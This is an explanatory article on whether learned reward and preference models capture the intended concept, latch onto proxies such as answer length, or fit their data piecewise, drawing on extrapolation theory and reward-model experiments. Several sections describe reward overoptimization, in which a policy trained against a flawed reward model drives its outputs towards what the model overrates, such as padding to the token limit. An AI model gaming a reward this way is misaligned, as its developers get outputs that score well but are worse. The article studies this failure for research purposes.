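# Do learned reward and preference models extrapolate concepts or only fit their training data piecewise?

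## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for it to extrapolate a concept?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model that already writes fluent text to write text that people prefer. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good poem, so developers collect judgements of example responses and train the reward model to predict them. The reward model can then score far more responses than people could read.

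Many of those responses differ from anything the judges saw. They may be longer, in another language, or written by a language model that training has already pushed towards high scores. Whether the reward model still scores them correctly depends on whether it learned the quality the judges cared about or something that happened to be correlated with it in the responses they judged.

### From comparisons to scores

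Most of the data are comparisons, because people usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to score one. In an early version of the method, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four continuations of a text. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that this dataset had 33,000 prompts, each yielding 6 to 36 pairs. Two labellers agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, so a good part of the variation in the labels was noise or honest disagreement.

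Developers collect comparisons in a similar way today. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, labellers often mark how strongly they prefer one response, and developers then usually reduce the mark to a plain choice. Many teams replace some or all of the human labellers with AI models. Developers also try to compare responses from the model they are about to train, or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write. Lambert also points out that a "chosen" response is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong, and that the labels reflect the labellers' own biases, including a preference for long answers and flattery.

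Developers build a reward model by adding a reward head to a trained language model. The reward head is a linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token (the last word or word fragment) into one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical recent example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a linear layer on top. Its developers trained it for a single pass through human comparisons, and longer training gave no improvement. In such a network, all but a few thousand of the weights start with the values learned in language training.

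The training loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the score. Then

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss for one pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), and training adjusts the weights to reduce its average over all pairs. The loss is about 0.05 if the network scores the preferred response 3 points above the other, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

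Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. The loss also has no term for responses that nobody compared, so their scores are by-products of the network's architecture, its language pretraining and the course of reward training.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-n: sample n responses from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. Developers maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The constant β sets how much movement costs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

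best policy(y given x) ∝ starting model(y given x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 1, a response that the reward model overrates by 5 points becomes about 148 times more likely, relative to the others, than it should be. The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies.

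The KL term helps keep the text fluent. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that it also keeps the policy's outputs close to the samples the reward model was trained on. The standard recipe thus already includes a safeguard against scores that may be unreliable far from those samples.

### Implicit and generative reward models, and value classifiers

An implicit reward model scores a response using a language model's own probabilities instead of a separate reward head. The score is β ln(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)), where π is the language model under training and π_ref is a reference model, usually the same model before training. A response scores well if training has made it more probable. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit and standard reward models generalise differently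 even when they start from the same network and use the same data and loss. How a reward model scores unfamiliar responses therefore depends on more than its training data.

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement in words. In *GRAM* (2025), the model reads both responses, and the score is the probability that it names response A as the better one. Other versions write a critique and then a verdict, and developers usually train them on whether the verdict is right, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), generative reward models generalise more robustly to unfamiliar data, but Lambert reports that they tend to score lower than standard reward models on benchmarks. Both could be true, since a benchmark average can hide a difference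 that appears only on unusual inputs.

A value classifier labels one text at a time, for example as harmful, honest or morally acceptable. ("Value" has its moral sense here. In reinforcement learning it also means an estimate of future reward, and Lambert warns that papers often mix the two.) The InstructGPT labellers gave labels of this kind alongside their rankings when they marked whether or not a response gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. Outcome reward models, which estimate whether a solution to a problem is correct, also train on individually labelled solutions rather than pairs. Such labels fix an absolute threshold, which comparisons cannot do, but they constrain the classifier no more than comparisons would on texts unlike the labelled ones.

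### The training range

Extrapolation means scoring inputs outside the training range, which textbooks define as the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points. This definition isn't useful for large networks. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that once data have more than about a hundred dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull. By this standard, a reward model extrapolates almost every time it scores a new input, including ordinary test data on which it does well.

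A looser definition is more useful. The training range is the region of prompts, responses and feature values that the training data cover, where features are properties a person can name, such as length, language, subject, difficulty, or which model wrote the text. The range also depends on how features combine. If every long answer in the data was correct, a long wrong answer lies outside the range, even though the data include both long answers and wrong answers. The drawback of this definition is that an input can be familiar in one respect and unfamiliar in another, so a result about one kind of shift may not hold for another.

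### Concept, proxy or patchwork

A reward model that does well on held-out comparisons from its training range may have learned a structured concept, an internal rule that matches what the labels were about and so stays correct outside that range. It may instead have learned a proxy feature, a simpler property such as length that correlates with quality in the training data but may not elsewhere. Or it may have learned a piecewise fit, a set of local approximations that are accurate near the training data but unconstrained away from it.

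In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) draw a similar division between rules that fit only the training examples, "shortcuts" that also pass tests on similar data, and the intended rule. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned positions. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position as the right rule. A piecewise fit doesn't belong exactly to any of these categories. It can pass tests on similar data as well as a shortcut does, and the two differ only on data further from the training examples.

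The usual two-way question, concepts or piecewise fitting, is too coarse because a reward model can also extrapolate a proxy for the intended concept. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" applies that rule consistently to responses of any size, and it is wrong about them in a consistent way. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes the same point about a graph problem in which a network can get every training example right by checking whether two points are connected at all, when the true task asks for something more specific. The simpler rule "is not nonsense", which is why it fits the training examples well. Someone who knows the proxy can predict where the scores will go wrong and perhaps correct them, but a piecewise fit has no single rule to predict from.

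Answer length is one example of a proxy feature. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer (477 words). An older model performed at chance on the answers of ordinary length but chose the padded correct answer over the wrong one at a high rate. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the bias toward length, penalized padding instead, in some cases enough to score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The experiment shows that these models respond to length when correctness stays fixed. It does not establish that 477 words lay outside their training range, so it is better evidence that the models use a proxy feature than that they extrapolate in any particular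 way.

### A worked example

Let L be the length of a response in hundreds of words, and suppose that true quality depends only on length, with q(L) = 6L − L². Quality rises up to 300 words, then falls because of padding. The training responses run from 50 to 200 words. Suppose also that there are three reward models. The first has learned the true rule. The second has learned the straight line 1 + 3.5L, which matches true quality at both ends of the training range. The third gives any response the true quality of the training response closest to it in length.

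| Length in words | True rule | Straight line | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 200 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 300 | 9 | 11.5 | 8 |
| 800 | −16 | 29 | 8 |

Between 50 and 200 words, the true rule and the line both score longer responses higher, and the nearest-neighbour model copies the true score of the closest training response. All three rank every training pair the same way. They also agree on new pairs from this range, except when two responses tie because they share a nearest neighbour, which becomes rare as the training data grow denser. Pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score, therefore cannot distinguish the three within this range. At 800 words, the true rule gives −16, the line gives 29 and the nearest-neighbour model gives 8.

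Comparing predicted probabilities instead of accuracy helps only a little. For a 50-word response against a 125-word one, the chance of preferring the longer is 96% under the true rule and 93% under the line, a gap large enough to detect with many repeated labels. But the nearest-neighbour model would match the true rule exactly, because it has a training response at 125 words. Lamparth and colleagues prove a related, more general result about attempts to remove a single bias from a reward model. A real fix, a shift of the bias onto another feature and an overcorrection can look identical under every score computed on a fixed test distribution, even if the tester knows the true reward. To tell them apart, the tester needs responses from the policy that the altered reward produces.

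The straight line has some theoretical basis, since a theorem shows that simple networks approach straight lines far from their training data. But the example is unrealistic because a real reward model starts from a language model whose training text includes many complaints about rambling answers, so the comparisons are not its only source of information about what happens past 200 words.

### Splintering and deliberate extension

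The researcher Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at Aligned AI, introduced two terms for this problem. *Model splintering* occurs when the features on which someone built a concept or a goal stop occurring together. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to these new cases while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates both with the definition of death. In its account, people once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and coincided with everything else that death involves. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons, and people had to redefine death in terms of the brain.

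On this view, nearly every concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features, and ordinary training tends to produce models that rely on the simplest one. A classifier trained on pictures of wolves in snow and foxes on grass may learn to distinguish white backgrounds from green ones. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end tended to run right even when the coin was placed elsewhere.

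Armstrong concludes that values must be extended deliberately, because training data never cover every situation that a capable system will meet or create, and more data of the same kind will not change that. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a toy case in which pictures of smiling people have "happy" written on them and pictures of unsmiling people have "sad" written on them. A reward learned from these pictures could refer to the face or to the writing. When the system meets pictures in which the two disagree, it should produce both candidate rewards instead of continuing with the one it had. Armstrong sees no theory showing that this approach must succeed or must fail for human values, and he regards the question as largely experimental.

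He observes that some concepts have a single successor after a break, as inertial mass did when relativity replaced Newtonian mechanics, while others have several. The everyday notion of temperature, for example, led to both a physical quantity and the study of how warmth feels. This complicates the idea of a structured concept. In the length example, the formula q(L) determines what is correct at 800 words. But careful people might extend "harmful" or "honest" in different ways to a situation no labeller has imagined, and then "stays correct outside the training range" has no single meaning. Tests of reward models mostly avoid this problem by using cases where people agree, such as mathematics with known answers.

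### What each possibility predicts

Three kinds of evidence can help show which possibility holds. Transfer tests measure accuracy on unfamiliar data. Optimisation curves show how the proxy reward (the reward model's own score) and the gold reward (the score used to represent true quality) change as a policy trains. Internal measurements often use a probe, a small model trained on a network's activations to find out what they encode.

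| | Transfer tests | Optimisation curves | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured concept | Accuracy holds, even where surface features point the wrong way | Gold rises with proxy, then levels off | A signal for quality that works in new domains with surface features held fixed |
| Proxy feature | Accuracy falls below chance where proxy and quality conflict | Gold peaks and falls while proxy climbs, and outputs drift in one nameable direction | A signal for the proxy, whose removal changes scores in a predictable way |
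| Piecewise fit | Accuracy decays towards chance with distance from the data | Gold stalls or falls at points that vary from one reward model to the next | Signals that work in one region and fail in others |

Below-chance accuracy is the most informative entry. Given a 200-word and an 800-word response, the straight line scores the longer one 21 points higher when the shorter one is better by 24. The nearest-neighbour model scores them equally. An average over many test pairs can hide this difference, because a proxy that is right on half the pairs and wrong on the other half also scores 50%. A transfer test therefore needs pairs chosen so that the suspected proxy favours the worse response.

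Optimisation curves are harder to interpret. If a policy follows the straight line, it passes the best length of 300 words, and its quality falls back to 8 at 400 words and to 0 at 600, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Real runs can show this pattern, which is known as overoptimization. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where a written checklist supplied the reward, the gold score peaked at 31% and then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. But optimisation pushes a policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, so scattered local errors can produce the same curve as one large proxy. The direction in which the outputs move is more informative. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which used a reward deliberately built on surface features, training drove a legal reasoning model's outputs to the limit of their token budget while the true reward stayed near zero. A learned reward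 model that relied on a similar proxy should push its policy towards a similar extreme in every run.

A positive finding from internal measurements is stronger evidence than a negative one. Fein and colleagues subtracted the average internal state for concise answers from the average for padded ones, then removed that direction from the network's state before the reward head. They found that this reduced the effect of length while preserving accuracy on ordinary answers. The same kind of correction was not enough for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. That failure is equally consistent with a patchwork of local fits and with a coherent feature that the network encodes in a way no single direction can capture.

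## How do neural networks behave beyond their training data?

The clearest mathematical results concern a simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron with ReLU units. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes each result z through max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is therefore either off, with output zero, or on, with an output that depends linearly on its inputs. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network computes one linear function (plus a constant). The slope changes when a unit switches, so the network as a whole is a piecewise-linear function.

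Training data determine where the creases go. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted networks with twelve hidden units to the curve x² between −3 and 3. When they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the number of creases in use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the creases were better placed. There are no data beyond the last training point to place a crease, so the outermost pieces continue indefinitely.

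A network can be piecewise-linear without being a "piecewise fit" in the sense of the previous section. For example, the absolute value |x| consists of two straight pieces, and a ReLU network trained on data from both sides of the corner extrapolates it correctly to any distance.

### Straight lines outside the data

A ReLU network has finitely many pieces, so along any ray it must become straight eventually. The practical question is how soon. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a rate. Take a direction v from the origin and a point tv far along it. Then for any further step h,

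f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h as t → ∞,

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. The network's slope comes within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε, so going ten times further out cuts the remaining deviation to roughly a tenth. The reason is geometric. With one hidden layer, a ray crosses each unit's switching boundary at most once, and the further out it goes, the fewer units are left to switch.

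The proof assumes two layers of weights, squared loss and the "neural tangent kernel regime": an infinitely wide network that starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimally small steps. In that regime, every prediction is a weighted sum of fixed similarities between the new input and the training inputs, which makes the mathematics tractable. No real network meets these conditions, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary ones, with two or four layers, on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions. They covered more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each one they followed 5,000 random directions outwards from the edge of the training range and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each. R-squared, which equals 1 for a perfect line, exceeded 0.99 in more than 96% of the results. (The main text rounds this up to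 "always"; the lower figure is in the appendix.)

Suppose a network has learned x² from points between −1 and 4. The curve's slope at 4 is 8, so a network that continues in a straight line at this slope predicts 16 + 8 × 6 = 64 at x = 10, instead of 100. At x = 100 it predicts 784 instead of 10,000. The slope at −1 is −2, so at x = −10 it predicts 19 instead of 100. A real network would do a little worse on the right, because its last linear piece averages the slope over a stretch of the curve. If that piece begins at 3.5, its slope is 7.5 and the prediction at x = 10 is 61. Small errors inside the training range don't imply small errors outside it. A ten-unit network that Rocha and colleagues trained on this same range was never off by more than 0.27 within it.

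The network in this example still ranks 10 above 5, because the line and the curve both rise. A reward model that only has to pick the better of two responses can misjudge the size of the gap without harm. The ranking becomes wrong when the true function starts to fall outside the data, as quality does in the earlier length example. Once a policy trains against the scores, their sizes matter too.

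Straight-line growth results from how networks train; their architecture does not require it. For one-dimensional inputs, *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) constructs ReLU networks that pass through every training point and stay constant outside the range of the data. It also shows that if a target's slope never exceeds L, some ReLU network approximates it with an error beyond the training cube of at most L times the distance from the cube, plus a small remainder. These results prove that such networks exist, but ordinary training has no particular tendency to find them.

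### A spurious correlation is a missing direction

The second theorem of Xu and colleagues shows that if the target is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin, the same kind of network converges to the target everywhere as examples accumulate, including far outside the training range. In d dimensions, as few as 2d examples can be enough if they lie along d perpendicular directions and their opposites. In the experiments, errors were small when the training data surrounded the origin and much larger when one input was fixed at 0.1 or some inputs took only positive values.

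Ordinary linear regression needs only d linearly independent examples to recover a linear function of d inputs, because it can fit only linear functions. A ReLU network can also fit functions that change slope at the origin, so it needs data on both sides of the origin to rule out such a change.

This gives a geometric interpretation of spurious correlations. In Xu and colleagues' example, camels appear only in deserts. If one axis represents the animal's shape and another the background, all the training images lie along one diagonal, with no data in the direction where shape and background disagree.

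In a hypothetical example, a linear model trains on a single kind of comparison, in which a camel on sand should score above a cow on grass. The two pictures differ by 1 on the shape feature and by 2 on the background feature. Any weights that satisfy w_shape + 2w_background = 3 produce the same gap of 3 points. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights only in the direction of the observed difference, so it reaches that gap with weights of 0.6 and 1.2. When the model then compares a camel on grass with a cow on sand, shape gives the camel 0.6 points and background gives the cow 2.4, so the cow scores 1.8 points higher. The background got most of the influence only because its feature had the larger numerical range.

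*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) applies the idea to a network's internal features, and predicts that the network will fail on test inputs that lie along feature directions the training data did not cover. The paper's network, trained on handwritten digits, recognised printed 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 fairly well but 6, 7 and 9 poorly. These uneven results look more like a piecewise fit than a general concept of digit shape, though one small network is weak evidence.

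### When the features already contain the curve

Some networks extrapolate on tasks that are far from linear. Graph neural networks, which compute over nodes and the links between them, can find shortest paths in graphs larger than any they trained on. The standard algorithm updates a node's distance by taking the minimum, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the link. If the architecture has a minimum built in, the learned part only has to add two numbers, which is a linear task. In an architecture that sums over neighbours instead, the learned part must approximate the minimum, which it can do only within the training range.

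From cases like this, Xu and colleagues hypothesise that a network extrapolates well when its architecture or input features already supply the necessary non-linearity, leaving it only nearly linear steps to learn. They trained shortest-path networks on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes and tested them on graphs of 50 to 70, and the version with the built-in minimum did better. In a second task, predicting the motion of bodies under gravity, they supplied each pair's mass times displacement divided by distance cubed. The network could have computed this from its existing inputs, but supplying it directly improved predictions for unseen masses and distances. They proved the hypothesis only for a simplified network that finds the largest number of links at any node, and the support for it in other cases comes from examples.

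Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained identical networks on sin(x) between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. With x as the input, the error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it, but with sin x and cos x as inputs, it was 0.3% in both. These two inputs place every x on the same circle, so test points that were far from the training points in x now fall among them. The same change of inputs cut the error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, from 226.2% to 0.1% with its weights unchanged.

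Aguilar and colleagues also fitted x² between 1 and 2 and tested up to 10, using the logarithms of both input and output, which make the target a straight line. Linear regression continued the line with an error of 3.2%, but a multilayer network trained on the same logarithms had an error of 83.3% because it did not exploit the straightness. So extrapolation depends on the model fitted to the features as well as on the features themselves, and a linear model has an advantage.

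### Is an exact match necessary?

Rocha and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that a model generalises outside its training data only if its representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A close approximation is not enough, because a close fit on the training range does not carry over outside it. They add that the data must also be enough to identify the right function among those the model can represent. For example, a ReLU network can exactly represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it will not produce the other forty-seven.

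Their main experiment uses the function sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and test points out to 4. A network with sine units fitted the training data ten to a hundred times more closely than a ReLU network, but its error at the unseen distances was still 1.10 to 1.31. Always answering zero would have done better, since the function never exceeds 1 in size. A search over formulas recovered the function. At 56.3% of the distant points, where the function repeats values from the training range, the formula's error was about 10⁻¹⁶, against 4.43 for an ensemble of six networks. But the researchers had included sine among the search's building blocks, and the search failed when they removed it. The experiment therefore shows how much the right building blocks help with extrapolation, but provides little evidence about how a system could acquire them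 from data.

Another of their tests bears more directly on reward models. Networks were trained to predict 1/r², which depends only on the distance r from the centre. Those that computed r exactly and learned the rest had an error of 0.046 at unseen angles and 4.88 at unseen distances. Ordinary networks had an error of 2.42 at unseen distances. One model can therefore extrapolate almost perfectly under one kind of shift and badly under another, depending on which parts of the computation are exact.

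Rocha and colleagues say their criterion is not a theorem, and they limit the argument about divergence to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. The criterion is also too strict for reward models, which can be useful without being exact. A reward model only has to put the better response first or miss by a little, and nobody has a generating formula for the quality of an answer. Rocha and colleagues also discuss GraIL, which predicts missing links in networks of facts and works on entirely new graphs even though a fitted network does the scoring. *Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that trained networks in scientific computing often generalise much further from their training data than pessimistic guarantees imply. The criterion is more convincing as a guide to where errors will grow than as a proof that approximations are worthless outside the data.

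### Normalisation, depth and the drift towards a constant

Language models differ from these small networks in their units, their depth and their use of attention. Many use smoother units such as GELU, but these don't help much with extrapolation. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with 64 GELU units and got about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000. Depth adds more pieces inside the training range but no information about what lies beyond it. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, multiplies functions of the input together. A transformer is therefore not piecewise linear, and the straight-line theorem does not cover it.

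Normalisation has a larger effect on extrapolation. A layer norm shifts and rescales the numbers in a layer so that they have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide ReLU network keeps its expected output within a finite bound for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In their small-scale tests, the outputs of networks without a layer norm continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with one quickly levelled off.

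Levelling off helped when Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on smaller proteins and tested them on larger ones. R-squared on the large proteins was 0.50 with a layer norm and 0.31 without. Levelling off is wrong when the true trend continues, and they do not claim that bounded predictions are correct. Their proof extends to some other architectures, again at infinite width, but does not cover a finite transformer that starts from pretrained weights.

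Experiments on larger networks also suggest that predictions don't keep rising or falling in a straight line as inputs move further from the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches and different kinds of product review. Predictions drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best single answer a model could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is the overall frequency of each label.

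They trace the drift to shrinking signals. A trained layer's weights line up with the internal states that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce states that line up less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants determine most of the output. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are built to fool the network. This exception matters for reward models because optimising a policy against one is also a search for inputs with unusual scores.

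The two sets of findings are compatible. Outputs diverge in a straight line in networks with few inputs, no normalisation and an unbounded output, while they drift toward a middling value in networks with many inputs and often with normalisation or a bounded output. Rocha and colleagues accept this division, but argue that the drift is in some respects more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

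### What carries over to reward models

A reward head computes w · h + b, where h is the language model's final internal state. Many language models normalise h just before this step, which limits the size of any score. The limit can still be far above the scores of the training responses, so a reward model can still greatly overrate a response.

The head is linear in h, the same form that extrapolated correctly in the logarithm experiment. It will score unfamiliar responses correctly if quality is a linear function of h for those responses too, and if the comparisons vary in enough directions to fix the weights. Pretraining could make the first condition hold. Xu and colleagues suggest that models such as BERT, an early pretrained language model, transfer well because unlabelled text teaches them useful non-linearities beyond the range of the labelled data, and may lead them to represent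 unfamiliar texts close to familiar ones with the same meaning. They did not test this explanation. The second condition raises the camel problem again, with thousands of features. If correctness and confident tone always go together in the comparisons, the head can fit them by putting weight on either.

The analogy has limits. Developers usually train the whole network, not just the head, so h changes too, and they use a logistic loss rather than a squared one. A response also cannot be multiplied by ten, so "far along a ray" has no direct meaning for text. Even so, the theory makes it unlikely that comparisons alone would produce a structured concept that extends beyond the data. A network with pretrained features could still learn one, and the theory does not settle whether reward models usually fail by learning a consistent proxy or a patchwork of local fits.

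The closest experiment on actual reward models favours piecewise fitting, at least where the model lacks knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained reward models from Llama 2 7B to predict whether an answer to a factual question was correct (1) or not (0). Half the training answers to familiar questions were correct. The training answers to questions beyond the base model's knowledge were all correct in one version and all wrong in the other. As test questions became less familiar, the scores drifted towards 1 in the first version and towards 0 in the second, whether or not the answer was correct. The scores defaulted to the labels of the unfamiliar training examples, not to the average label across all training examples.

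Those models learned from absolute labels, which gave their outputs a fixed value to drift towards. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it sets no such value. If reward models trained with it also drift towards a constant, they should give two unfamiliar responses nearly equal scores, and their pairwise accuracy should fall towards 50%, as it would with any piecewise fit.

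## Do comparisons determine which concept is learned?

A comparison constrains only the difference between two scores. How a reward model scores new responses therefore depends on which differences the training data constrain and how the network generalizes beyond them. Very different scoring rules can give the same difference for every pair in the data, and more comparisons of the same kind do not always distinguish them.

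### What the data leave open

Some of this freedom is harmless. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss. It also doesn't change the result of best-of-n or the best policy under a KL penalty, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor. The constant matters only when someone compares scores across prompts or sets a fixed threshold for an acceptable answer.

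The problem is more serious when responses to the same prompt fall into groups that are never compared with each other. For example, if labellers only compare A with B and C with D, adding 10 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change the loss, but it can lift both above A and B. Real prompts often have only one compared pair, so every other possible response is a group of its own. The comparisons constrain the scores of these other responses only through features they share with responses compared elsewhere.

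*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives a small example for implicit reward models. A prompt has three possible responses. The data contain one judgement favouring the first over the second, one favouring the second over the first, and none about the third. Any policy that gives the first two equal probability minimises the loss, even one that puts almost all its probability on the third. A separate reward model would have the same ambiguity. But an implicit reward model's scores are also its output probabilities, so an arbitrary score for an unseen response directly changes what the model writes.

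Comparisons are also ambiguous when two features always vary together. Suppose that in every training pair one answer is one unit more correct and one unit more confident than the other, and labellers choose it 95% of the time. The best fit is a reward gap of about 3. In a linear reward model, the gap is the sum of the two weights, so weights of 3 for correctness and 0 for confidence, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5 all fit equally well. On a new pair with a hesitant correct answer and a confident wrong one, the first model puts the correct answer 3 points ahead, the second puts it 3 points behind, and the third gives a tie. Since the data don't favour any of the three, the training procedure and the network's starting weights determine which one is learned, as they did with the camels and deserts.

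### Margins and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out how well a set of comparisons pins down a reward function. They begin with what the Bradley–Terry loss recovers when data are unlimited. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, p⁺ and p⁻, the recovered score is

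r(x, y) = ln(p⁺(y given x) / p⁻(y given x)), up to a constant.

A response that is three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gets a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. The target is whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones in the dataset. If labellers favour long answers, length is part of the target, and more data will only make the estimate of its contribution more precise. When developers make the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are no longer independent, and a Bradley–Terry model may not fit the preferences. Training then finds the Bradley–Terry model that minimises the KL divergence between predicted and actual preferences.

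With limited data, a reward model's accuracy on new pairs depends on each pair's margin, which is the difference between its two true scores, and on the model's error in estimating that difference. The model still ranks a pair correctly if the error is smaller than the margin, so larger margins leave room for larger errors.

Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons cover the distinctions that matter in the test. Take any two reward functions f and g that the model could represent, and write Δf and Δg for the gaps they assign to a pair. Then

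connectivity = the minimum over f and g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²],

where E_train and E_test are averages over training and test pairs. Connectivity is 1 if the two sets of pairs have the same distribution. It is 0 if some pair of reward functions agrees on all the training comparisons and disagrees on the test, which is exactly the situation with correctness and confidence above.

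Features that move together almost always are nearly as bad. Suppose correctness and confidence point the same way in 99% of training pairs and opposite ways in 1%, while the test has half of each. For linear reward models the connectivity works out at 0.02. Pukdee and colleagues proved a guarantee of the form

accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − D × C / (k² × connectivity), for any k > 0,

where the margin counts without its sign, D is a constant and C is a term that grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. At a connectivity of 0.02 the second term is 50 times larger than at 1, and making up for that by volume alone would take about 2,500 times as many comparisons. At zero connectivity no amount of data helps.

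The proof assumes that the model can represent the true score, that scores are bounded and that the data fit a Bradley–Terry model, and it describes a worst case. In simulations with 16 items and a known true score, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. In the same simulations, connectivity was about 4 (this version of the measure can exceed 1) when the rejected responses were of mixed quality, and below 0.04 when they were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good.

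To test the idea on real preferences, Pukdee and colleagues froze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained four linear reward heads on its embeddings, each on 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset. Two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, emphasise safety. The other two are SHP and UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The researchers then evaluated all four heads on the same UltraFeedback test pairs.

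| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback, which had large margins and fairly high connectivity, did best. They conclude that good generalisation needs both large margins and high connectivity.

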